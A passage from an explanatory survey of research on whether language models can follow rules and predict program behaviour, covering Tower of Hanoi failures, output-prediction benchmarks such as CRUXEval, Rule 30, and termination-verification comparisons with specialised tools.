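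Shojaee and colleagues have some evidence against such a simple explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the chance of an error were the same on every move, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first error came. But they ran only 25 attempts at each size, and the first error's position varies a lot by chance. With a 1% chance of error on each move, 37% of attempts would get past move 100 and 39% would fail by move 50.

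They also tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when it always chose the most probable token. It failed completely at eight disks, but with random choice it still solved 18.2% at that size. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a network can still make slips without it if its internal calculation is slightly wrong on some inputs.

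The researchers answer the objection that models have already learned the Tower of Hanoi by pointing to Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify which move is right, so a model that follows it still has to search. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models can't carry out a known sequence of steps.

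### Replies about length, scoring and tools

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely with Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests for the models' failures. Its most damaging objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple's scoring counted every attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

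Lawsen also argued that long solutions can exceed the models' output limits. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full list for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. He acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before this, and suggested that the models had stopped early on purpose, citing one output that stated the list was being cut short. Scoring such an answer as a failure of reasoning would be a mistake. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Shortening the list on purpose doesn't explain an illegal move at that point.

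Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens with "very high accuracy", although he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a maths teacher who sets an integral wants to see whether the student can solve it, even though software could.

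A program that solves the puzzle is a statement of its rule. Lawsen's result shows that models could state the rule, which is consistent with Apple's result that they could not carry it out for hundreds of moves in writing. Apple's result matters little to a user whose system can run the program, but it matters more for tasks that are hard to turn into code.

### Longer runs and stronger models

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that the models in Apple's study had the right plan, because they followed it for many moves, but failed while carrying it out. They designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt gives a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then receives one word at a time and must keep a running total of the matching numbers.

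All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 words without an error. Accuracy on individual words also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at word 100, even though it was now scored only on whether it updated the total correctly. Larger models had this problem too. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not, and they remained accurate even when all the earlier answers were wrong. So an early mistake can cause later ones, and a model that knows how to add may look as if it has forgotten the rule.

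The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, for example, raises the length at which half of all runs succeed from 69 steps to 693. The task is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because the numbers can be added in any order.

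Models sometimes fail on long procedures by carrying out too few steps, rather than by getting a step or the rule wrong. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested fifteen models on procedures of 5 and 95 steps. Every model carried out too few steps more often on the longer procedures. The share of answers with exactly the right number of steps fell by more than 50 percentage points in two models and by less than 3 in two others. This fits Lawsen's suggestion that models cut long work short, though it doesn't explain the early illegal moves in Apple's tests.

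*LEAD* (2026) describes a more direct check for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The prompt contains the best strategy and the current position but none of the earlier moves, and the model gives one move and the resulting position. Errors therefore can't build up across steps, and the researchers can tell whether the model chose a wrong move or recorded the new position wrongly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include the newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, also attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound as the number of moves doubles.

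### Failures on short tasks

Compounding errors can't explain why a model fails at a task with only one or two steps. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model gave a correct method and illustrated it correctly with these two numbers.

Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to how language models work. Training mixes the different uses of a token, so "9.11" carries associations with software versions and dates as well as decimals. He also argues that the network can only approximate exact operations, and that models learn explanations and calculations as separate patterns of text, so nothing ensures that a model uses the method it describes. He expects the problem to persist in larger models unless their design changes.

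The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 supports part of this, since the model described the school method but used another. But the claim that networks can't perform exact operations is too strong, since the small network that Quirke and colleagues verified adds exactly within the range they checked. Zhang's argument also concerns models without tools or written reasoning, both of which he treats as workarounds. In the decimal example, the model may have known both ways of comparing the numbers and chosen the wrong one, since version 9.11 of a program does come after version 9.9.

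*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar failures with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It treats a concept as a function that marks each possible example as correct or incorrect. Nobody can check every example, so an exam uses a few questions that only people with the right function are likely to answer correctly. This works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that definition and write haikus with the same mistake. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes such an exam but has the wrong function, so that it makes mistakes elsewhere that people who pass would not make.

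The seven models in the main test defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when asked to edit an example. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, while random guessing would misclassify 50%. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

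The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but a few examples don't show how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it. A student can often recite the definition of a sunk cost and still fail to recognize one in a story.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models agree with themselves. They asked a model for either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt which it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons in writing, did so in fewer than 2%. In a different test, each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded the answers. o3-mini's grade was unexpected about a third of the time. They count every such case as a misunderstanding,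 but a model that understood the concept could have made a mistake while answering or grading.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares the strategies models describe with how they act in a game where competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of trials but acted correctly in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and under one of the five sets of instructions it acted correctly as often as it described a correct strategy, in 25.9% of trials. But it never described a correct strategy in more than 37% of trials, so in most cases it had no correct rule to apply.

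## How well do models predict what a program will output without running it?

A computer program states its rule exactly, and anyone can find the right output by running it. This makes programs convenient for testing what a language model knows about an unrun computation. In output prediction, a model gets a program and an input and has to say what the program returns, without running it. Here is a short example in Python:

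```python
def remove_evens(nums):
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            nums.remove(n)
    return nums
```

Given the list [2, 4, 6, 7], the function returns [4, 7], although its name and a quick reading of the code both suggest [7]. The code loops through the list and removes any even number it reaches, but Python keeps track of its place in the list by position. The loop first removes 2, which shifts 4 into the first position and leaves [4, 6, 7]. It then moves to the second position, which now holds 6, and removes that, leaving [4, 7]. The list has no third position, so the loop ends without checking the 4.

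For the input [1, 2, 3, 4], the function returns [1, 3], as its name suggests. A correct answer for this list therefore doesn't show whether someone traced the program or relied on its name.

Early chatbots sometimes relied on what a program looked like. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to simulate eight sorting algorithms. On long lists, it stopped simulating and just gave a sorted list, which was often right. With less common algorithms, it tried to trace the steps and failed even on short lists. All correct sorting algorithms return the same output for a given list, so a model that recognises one can get the output right without following its steps.

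The best-known test of output prediction is CRUXEval, which Alex Gu and colleagues published in 2024. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes it as a set of 800 machine-generated Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. Models have to predict the output for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output.

Scores on CRUXEval have risen close to the maximum. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on 684 CRUXEval functions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, predicted 36% of the outputs correctly. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, got 97%, and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 99%. But the functions and their outputs have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

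### Changed inputs and rewritten programs

Spiess and colleagues changed the original test items to find out how much of this success depends on them. They made ten new inputs for each function by altering the original input. Separately, they rewrote the functions without changing what they return, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or adding code that has no effect. In another version, they replaced the variable names with common names from popular Python projects. These changes should matter little to someone who traces the code.

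| Model | Original items | New inputs | Functions with every output right | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 83% | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 56% | 76% | 76% |

GPT-5.2's results look like those of a model that had memorised the original answers. But when the prompt also told the model to watch for types and errors, it got only 76% on the original functions with their original inputs, so the 99% may be the unusual figure. Perhaps the model recalled answers only when the prompt used the test's familiar wording, or perhaps something else about the 99% run was different.

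Another odd result is that GPT-5 Nano did much better than GPT-5.2 on new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano is a compressed version of a larger model, and that compression made it less likely to overfit. But they ran the commercial models at their default settings, which may not allow each model the same amount of written reasoning. The gap could therefore come from a difference in reasoning length rather than in knowledge.

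The share of functions for which a model gets every output right is closer to a test of whether it has the rule. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 80% chance of being right on each input, it would get all ten new inputs right for only about 10% of the functions. It did so for 56%, so its mistakes were concentrated in particular functions. For that 56%, it seems to have had a method that worked on every input tried, but because the ten inputs were similar, the method could be a shortcut that fails on others.

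Some of the altered inputs make a function crash. When asked for the output in these cases, GPT-5.2 named the correct error only 15% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. The researchers had originally asked for a value without mentioning errors. The scores rose to 81% and 98% after they added an instruction and an example to the prompt, so the low scores mostly reflected how the models had understood the question.

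### When plus means minus

A model that predicts outputs well might be following the rules of Python, or it might have learned what similar code usually returns. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities by changing the rules of the language. Their test, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language similar to C. The prompt contains the program and a complete set of formal rules for the language, including one that defines what "+" does to two numbers.

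In one version, the rules swap the meanings of common operators, so "+" subtracts, "−" adds, and "<" means "greater than". The expression 7 + 2 then equals 5, but a model that uses the usual meaning of "+" will answer 9. Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which are rare in training text, so a model can learn their meanings only from the rules.

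The researchers asked 11 models for the final value of every variable in 162 short programs adapted from human-written code. They wrote the rules in two notations, one with finer steps than the other, which is why the table gives ranges.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100% | 97–98% | 94–100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99–100% | 79% | 94–99% |
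| o3-mini | 100% | 41–63% | 84–95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7–71% | 82–86% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 93–95% | 3–21% | 72–77% |

Most of the models could read the rules, since they matched rules to descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test. They could also apply rules for symbols they hardly knew. Their performance dropped much more when operators were exchanged, which suggests that what they had learned about "+" and "−" interfered. A programmer who had to read "+" as "minus" would probably make similar mistakes.

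Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on learned associations instead of the supplied rules. When operators had their usual meanings, Qwen2.5 14B got 27–28% right without written reasoning and 68–70% with it. When the prompt exchanged the operators, it got 6% right without written reasoning and 2–4% with it. Writing out the steps apparently helped the model carry out the usual rules, even when the prompt had replaced them. A model could therefore fail this test by correctly tracing the program under the usual rules, so failing doesn't show that it only guesses at ordinary programs.

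Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with long programs. On randomly generated programs with a median length of nearly 800 lines, it got 69% right when the operators had their usual meanings, 26–39% when operators were exchanged, and 47–49% when the programs used unfamiliar symbols.

The researchers also asked for a complete record of each run of the short programs, including every rule applied and every intermediate state. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a perfect record in at most 35% of cases, and seven of the 11 models never did. The models often knew the output without being able to fully show how the rules lead to it. But a record fails if even one rule number is wrong, so a failed record may still be mostly correct.

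### Predicting only whether a program fails

Some of the same researchers wondered whether models were failing because the answers were so long. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), they therefore asked models only whether a program runs successfully or breaks a rule of the language and, if it breaks one, which rule.

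The dataset has 2,946 programs, made up of 491 working programs and five faulty versions of each, with a different error in each version. The errors were dividing by zero, taking a remainder on division by zero, using an undeclared variable, placing a "break" outside a loop, and placing a "continue" outside a loop. ("Break" leaves a loop and "continue" skips to its next round, so neither makes sense elsewhere.) In one example, the original program finds the whole-number square root of 10 by counting upwards, and the faulty version sets a variable to 0 inside the loop and then divides by it.

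All nine models were open-weight and had at most 32 billion parameters. On human-written programs in which operators had their usual meanings, the three best models got 97–99% right, compared with about 18% for random guessing. When the operators' meanings were exchanged, they got 71–81% right. On the long generated programs, the same exchange reduced the best model, a Qwen 32B model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, from about 90% to below 60%.

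Exchanging the operators is a weak test here of whether models use the new rules. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning changes, and it accounts for one program in six. A model that ignored the new rules could therefore get roughly 83% right. The best models scored slightly below that, and Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell when the operators were exchanged. The models may therefore have hardly used the new rules.

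This may also be why most models in this study had more trouble with the unfamiliar symbols, which replace every operator and keyword, than with exchanged operators. The median loss was 32 percentage points with the unfamiliar symbols and 19 with exchanged operators. In PLSemanticsBench, where every calculation mattered, exchanging the operators caused the larger loss.

A model can know that a program will finish without an error but not know what it will output. It can also spot many of these errors without tracing the program, because a misplaced "break" or an undeclared variable is visible in the text. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the rules of the language, but is little evidence that it can follow a long run. The test also doesn't cover whether a program ever stops. Some of the counted mistakes were minor. In one five-line program, a model correctly identified a remainder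 on division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

### Training a model on records of running programs

Most code in training data appears without a record of its execution, so the data contains few examples of how variables change at each step. Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on such examples. To produce them, its researchers ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line (*CWM*, 2025). A record for remove_evens would show the list changing from [2, 4, 6, 7] to [4, 6, 7] to [4, 7]. The model learned to predict which line Python would run next and the resulting values.

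To measure the effect of these records, the researchers trained smaller models of 8 billion weights with and without them. The records raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%. On the reverse task of finding an input, accuracy rose only from 45.8% to 51.5%. The models' success rate at fixing real software bugs hardly changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. So training on the records taught the models to work forwards through a program, but most of that ability didn't carry over to other programming tasks.

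The full-size model got 66.6% of CRUXEval questions right when it answered immediately and 87.7% when it first wrote a full trace in the format it had learned. With ordinary written reasoning it got 94.3% right, but used more than twice as many tokens as with the trace.

A model that has written a correct trace has already run the program, so accuracy after a full trace measures how well the model can run programs itself. The 66.6% is closer to a measure of how well it can predict the output of a program it has not run.

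*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) studied where the Code World Model's traces go wrong. Strings accounted for 73% of the model's wrong answers on CRUXEval, but only 46% of the outputs. In a controlled test that applied five functions one after another, the model was right every time with numbers, lists and five other types of data (with only ten examples of each), but only 25% of the time with strings.

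Ordinary slips don't explain this, because the model was right 95.3% of the time on individual string functions, and five independent steps at that rate would all succeed about 79% of the time. Rahmani attributes the failure to the way models divide text into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but the string "a-.-.b" is divided into tokens that don't include it, so a model asked to split the string at each "-." may fail to find the separator. The model may know the rule for splitting text and still be unable to apply it, because it doesn't receive the text as separate characters.

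Rahmani also gave the model programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. Most errors began when the model wrote down the wrong next line of the program, which made all the later values wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model got 90% of the final values right after 128 shuffles, or about one error in 1,200 steps. The model had learned how a line changes the variables, and it mainly failed at copying the program.

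### Longer runs

Accuracy usually falls as runs get longer. In the tests by Spiess and colleagues, the 14 models averaged 59% on runs with at most one decision, such as checking an "if" condition or continuing a loop, and 34% on runs with more than 27 decisions. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did no worse on runs with more decisions. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) found that models trained only on records from a debugger, a tool for stepping through programs, also became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict.

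*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, published in October 2026, compares models' predictions for short and long runs of the same program. It uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, many of them solutions to programming contests. Each model predicts the final output for two inputs, one that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. For the longer run, it also predicts the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends. The models had no tools. The table gives the share of correct predictions, counting missing answers as wrong.

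| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

One program in the test reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps two counts, a and b, both starting at 0. When it reads a 0, a becomes 1 and b becomes the old a plus the old b. When it reads a 1, a becomes the old b and b becomes the old a plus 1. After each character, it adds the new b to a running total, which it prints at the end. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times.

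Finding the output doesn't require tracing all 1,002 rounds. After one, two, three and four repetitions of "01", the total is 2, 6, 12 and 20, or 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. Each repetition adds 2 more to the total than the one before, so the pattern continues. After 501 repetitions, the total is 501 × 502 = 251,502, the correct output.

A model that answers 251,502 may have traced every round or, like Maya's colleague, found a shortcut. But looking only for a pattern in the total doesn't reveal the values of a and b. This may be one reason the models did worse when they had to give several variables, although those questions also used modified code and required a special answer format.

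In 2,397 comparisons that kept the Python program and model setting the same, models got only the shorter input right 528 times and only the longer input right 147 times. The number of steps may not explain the difference, since changing the input can also lead to larger numbers, longer outputs or different branches of the code. After the researchers adjusted for the model, the type of question and the source of the program, doubling the length of a run did not clearly raise the chance of an error.

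The hardest group was 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other settings produced no correct answers. With so few correct answers and only one routine, it is hard to tell which feature of the code caused the difficulty.

### Rule 30

If a program has a hidden pattern, a model can skip most of its steps. Some of the simplest programs with no known shortcut are cellular automata. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the elementary ones, in which each cell in a row holds 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some produce trivial behaviour, but Rule 30 produces chaotic behaviour.

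Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the first rows are:

```
row 0:        1
row 1:      1 1 1
row 2:    1 1 0 0 1
row 3:  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

Anyone can learn this rule in a minute, but no general shortcut to distant rows is known. In 2019 Stephen Wolfram offered prizes for answers to questions about the central column (here 1, 1, 0, 1), including whether it ever begins to repeat. A repeating cycle would provide a shortcut like the one for Maya's program. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that no finite starting pattern can produce a column that stays constant, but leaves the question open for other repeating columns.

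Wolfram calls a system "computationally irreducible" if its outcome can be known only by simulating every step. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls this idea misleading because predictability depends on the level of description. For example, the gas laws predict the pressure of the air in a room even though nobody can track every molecule. This is a fair objection to sweeping claims about unpredictability, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular cell in a cellular automaton will be 0 or 1.

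A mistake in a Rule 30 calculation never disappears if the row has no right-hand end, even when every later step is correct. Changing a cell always changes the next value of the cell to its right, because the other two cells involved only determine whether that value is the same as the changed cell or its opposite. The rightmost wrong cell in any row therefore causes an error one place further right in the next row. Reaching row 1,000 from a single 1 takes about a million cell updates, so a model that makes one random error per million updates on average will get about 63% of such runs wrong.

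Accuracy per cell can hide how often a model gets the whole output wrong. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) tests models on two-dimensional automata such as Conway's Game of Life, on a grid of 64 cells. A model sees eight frames and has to predict the next eight, which contain 512 cells. With 99.9% accuracy per cell and independent errors, it would still get at least one cell wrong in about 40% of runs. The paper therefore counts a prediction as correct only if every cell is right. This is also the right standard for judging whether a model knows a program's output, since an output with one wrong digit is a different output.

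### Answers without written steps

Models predict outputs much more accurately when they write out their reasoning. Across all four question types in the October 2026 benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with high reasoning and 24.5% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 63.8% with reasoning and 8.6% without, and Qwen3.8 27B got 39.3% and 6.3%. Each company defines its own reasoning settings, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable across models. GPT-5.6 Sol could still reason a little at its minimal setting.

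DeepSeek V4 Pro got 19.2% of the short runs right without written steps, whether by computing, recognising or guessing the answer. It got 91.5% right when it could write out its reasoning, so most of its failures without written steps don't mean that it lacked the rule.

Models are getting better at answering without written reasoning, but more slowly than with it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the task length at which a model that writes no reasoning succeeds half the time. This length doubles about half as fast as the one Kwa and colleagues measured for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. Without written reasoning, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across individual subjects. Redwood Research concludes that most progress since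 GPT-4 has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a single forward pass. Some of the questions test factual recall, so the estimates don't measure computation alone.

Researchers can also look for the answer inside a model while it is still writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) did this for tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of a certain digit. The model's internal prediction of the final answer was close to random at the start and stayed that way while the model went through the string. The precise answer emerged only one step before the reasoning was complete. In this case, the model had the rule from the start but did not have the output until it had almost finished applying the rule.

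On questions that depend more on a text's meaning than on a series of steps, an early hint of the answer sometimes appeared inside the model. These hints were less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked to respond immediately.

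## Can a model know that a program never stops, or that two programs always agree?

Suppose Maya changes her program so that it stops as soon as it reaches 47. She runs it for a million steps, and it is still going. This doesn't prove that it will run forever, because the next step could produce 47. Her colleague can prove that it never stops, because he noticed that the program repeats the same six numbers, and 47 is not one of them. He found the cycle with a short run, but to prove that it continues, he also had to know that each number depends only on the one before it.

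Other programs never return to an earlier state. For example, a program might keep adding 2 to a whole number x for as long as x is even. If x starts at 4 and can grow without limit, it goes through 6, 8, 10 and so on without repeating. The program never stops, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, but no run could show this by itself, however long it lasted.

A single input can show that two programs disagree, but a list of matching outputs can show that they always agree only if it covers every possible input. A model can in principle predict one output by tracing every step, but to answer a question about all inputs, or about a run that never ends, it needs an argument based on the code.

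### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever. If H outputs "never stops", D stops at once. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that D stops, and stops if H outputs that D never stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

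Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953. He proved that no program can decide a semantic property for all programs, unless every program has the property or none does. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it always stops, rather than how its text looks, such as whether it contains a "while" loop. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* that Rice's theorem also covers whether two programs are equivalent.

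Neither theorem rules out an answer for a particular program. The colleague's argument settles the question for Maya's program, and a tool can settle it for many others if it is allowed to answer "unknown" for the rest. Some cases are very hard, such as a program that searches for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Running this program can never show that it runs forever, but a proof of the hypothesis would.

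### Language models against specialised tools

The International Competition on Software Verification compares tools that try to prove facts about programs. Sultan and colleagues gave five language models the 2,328 C programs from the 2025 competition's termination category. About two-thirds stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. A model could answer that a program always stops, that the program can run forever, or that the answer is unknown. If it answered that the program can run forever, it also had to give a proof.

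The competition's scoring punishes mistakes heavily, especially a failure to spot an endless loop, which could freeze a working system.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "always stops" | 2 |
| Correct "can run forever", with a proof that a checker accepts | 1 |
| Correct "can run forever", without such a proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "can run forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "always stops" | −32 |

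Under this scoring, answering "always stops" raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 94%. The total gives equal weight to four categories of programs and has a maximum of 4,079.

The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. First, they used a single answer picked at random. Second, they picked ten answers, ignored any "unknown" among them, and counted a verdict only if the rest agreed. If the verdicts conflicted, they scored the result as "unknown".

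| Model | Score with one answer | Score when ten had to agree | Correct "can run forever" verdicts with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The best specialised tool, PROTON, scored 3,685, and the second best, UAutomizer, scored 3,334. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third with ten answers, but both would have finished behind UAutomizer with one. Qwen3-32B gained far more from the agreement rule than GPT-5 did. Its ten answers conflicted more often, leading to "unknown" on 23% of programs, compared with 3% for GPT-5, and this replaced many heavily penalised mistakes.

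The comparison with the tools is not exact. The tools had 15 minutes on four processor cores for each program, whereas the models produced ten full answers on much more expensive hardware. The programs and their correct labels were also public, so the models might have memorised some of them. Sultan and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because accuracy fell on longer programs and partly because the models did well in a new answer format. The drop on longer programs is weak evidence, since a model could also find long programs harder to memorise. Sultan and colleagues also report that changing the names in programs did not lower accuracy, though they tested this on a smaller set of Python programs.

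GPT-5 failed on 15% of the programs that run several threads at once, but on almost none of the simpler programs with loops, arrays or recursion.

### What counts as a proof

*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) points out that users have to trust a tool that gives only a verdict. They don't have to trust it if it also gives a proof that someone else can check. When a program has finitely many possible states, a proof that it can run forever can be a "lasso", a path that leads into a cycle and then repeats it forever. The six repeating numbers in Maya's program form a lasso that starts on the cycle itself.

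In the competition, a model draws this path as a graph. The points are stages of the run, and the arrows are lines of code, with any conditions that must hold. For the program that adds 2 to even numbers, one arrow reads in x, the next enters the loop on the assumption that x is even, and the last adds 2 and returns to the start of the loop. The model doesn't have to give a value for x. The researchers used UAutomizer to check whether the program could follow the path forever.

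GPT-5 usually gave the right verdict, but nearly three-fifths of its correct "can run forever" verdicts came with a graph that UAutomizer did not accept. None of its graphs had formatting errors, so the problem was in their content. Length seems to matter, since GPT-5's rejected graphs were for programs averaging about 10,400 tokens and its accepted ones were for programs averaging about 4,900. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's graphs passed 80% of the time. The competition accepts a graph if any of several checkers does, so using only UAutomizer may have made the acceptance rates too low.

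The models did not have to prove that a program always stops, so the scores don't show how often they could have justified that verdict, which was their most common correct one. A common way to prove it is to find a ranking function, which is a quantity that falls in every round of a loop and cannot fall below zero. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) is about producing these functions with language models.

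The researchers also tried a simpler kind of proof, in which a model states exactly which inputs make a program run forever. One of their programs takes two whole numbers, x and y, and repeats a step while y is above 0. If x is negative, the step sets y to −x − 1, and otherwise it subtracts 1 from y. When x is −1, y becomes 0 and the program stops. When x is −2, y becomes 1 and stays there, so the program never stops. The right answer is "x < −1 and y > 0", which covers infinitely many inputs.

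Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct condition 87% of the time on the 40 short programs, and 77% of the time on another 40 that involved products or squares. An automatic prover compared each answer with one written by a person. A condition counted as wrong if it covered only some of the inputs on which the program runs forever.

### Is a right verdict without a valid proof knowledge?

A person can know that the even-number program never stops without being able to draw its graph in the competition's format, and the same may be true of a model. Sultan and colleagues found programs for which a model gave the right condition but an invalid graph, and others for which it did the reverse. A rejected graph therefore doesn't show that the model had no good reason for its verdict. The models were also right far too often to be guessing.

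A model can reach the right answer from features that usually accompany endless loops, without an argument about the program itself. Under the algorithmic account of Halpern and colleagues, an algorithm that sometimes answers "yes" wrongly gives belief, not knowledge, and GPT-5 does sometimes answer wrongly. That standard is strict, since few people would meet it either.

The difference matters most to someone who has to rely on one verdict. She has evidence about this program if the checker accepts the proof, but otherwise she has only the model's record on other programs, which may not resemble hers. An unproved verdict from GPT-5 seems closer to an expert's opinion about a conjecture than to knowledge of a theorem. It can justify a bet or help her decide which programs to examine first, but it can't replace a proof where an endless loop would be dangerous.

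### The Code World Model's termination test

Meta's researchers had earlier built a smaller test, described in *CWM*, for their Code World Model, which they trained on records of running programs. They used another model to translate C programs into Python, and kept 115 that always stop and 115 that can run forever. The model being tested had to either say that a program always stops or name an input on which it runs forever.

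When they could write out their reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B both judged whether a program stops with about 94% accuracy. When they had to answer immediately, they got 37% and 49% right, no better than the 50% they would have got by always answering "stops". The high scores surprised the researchers, who had expected the task to be hard because no method works for every program.

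The check ran the program on each input for five seconds. The answer counted as correct if the program was still running and was already labeled as running forever on some input. This can give credit for an input on which the program is merely slow, but the labels prevent a worse mistake. If a program always stops but needs 7.5 million years on the input 42, a model gets no credit for answering that it runs forever, even though the program would still be running after five seconds.

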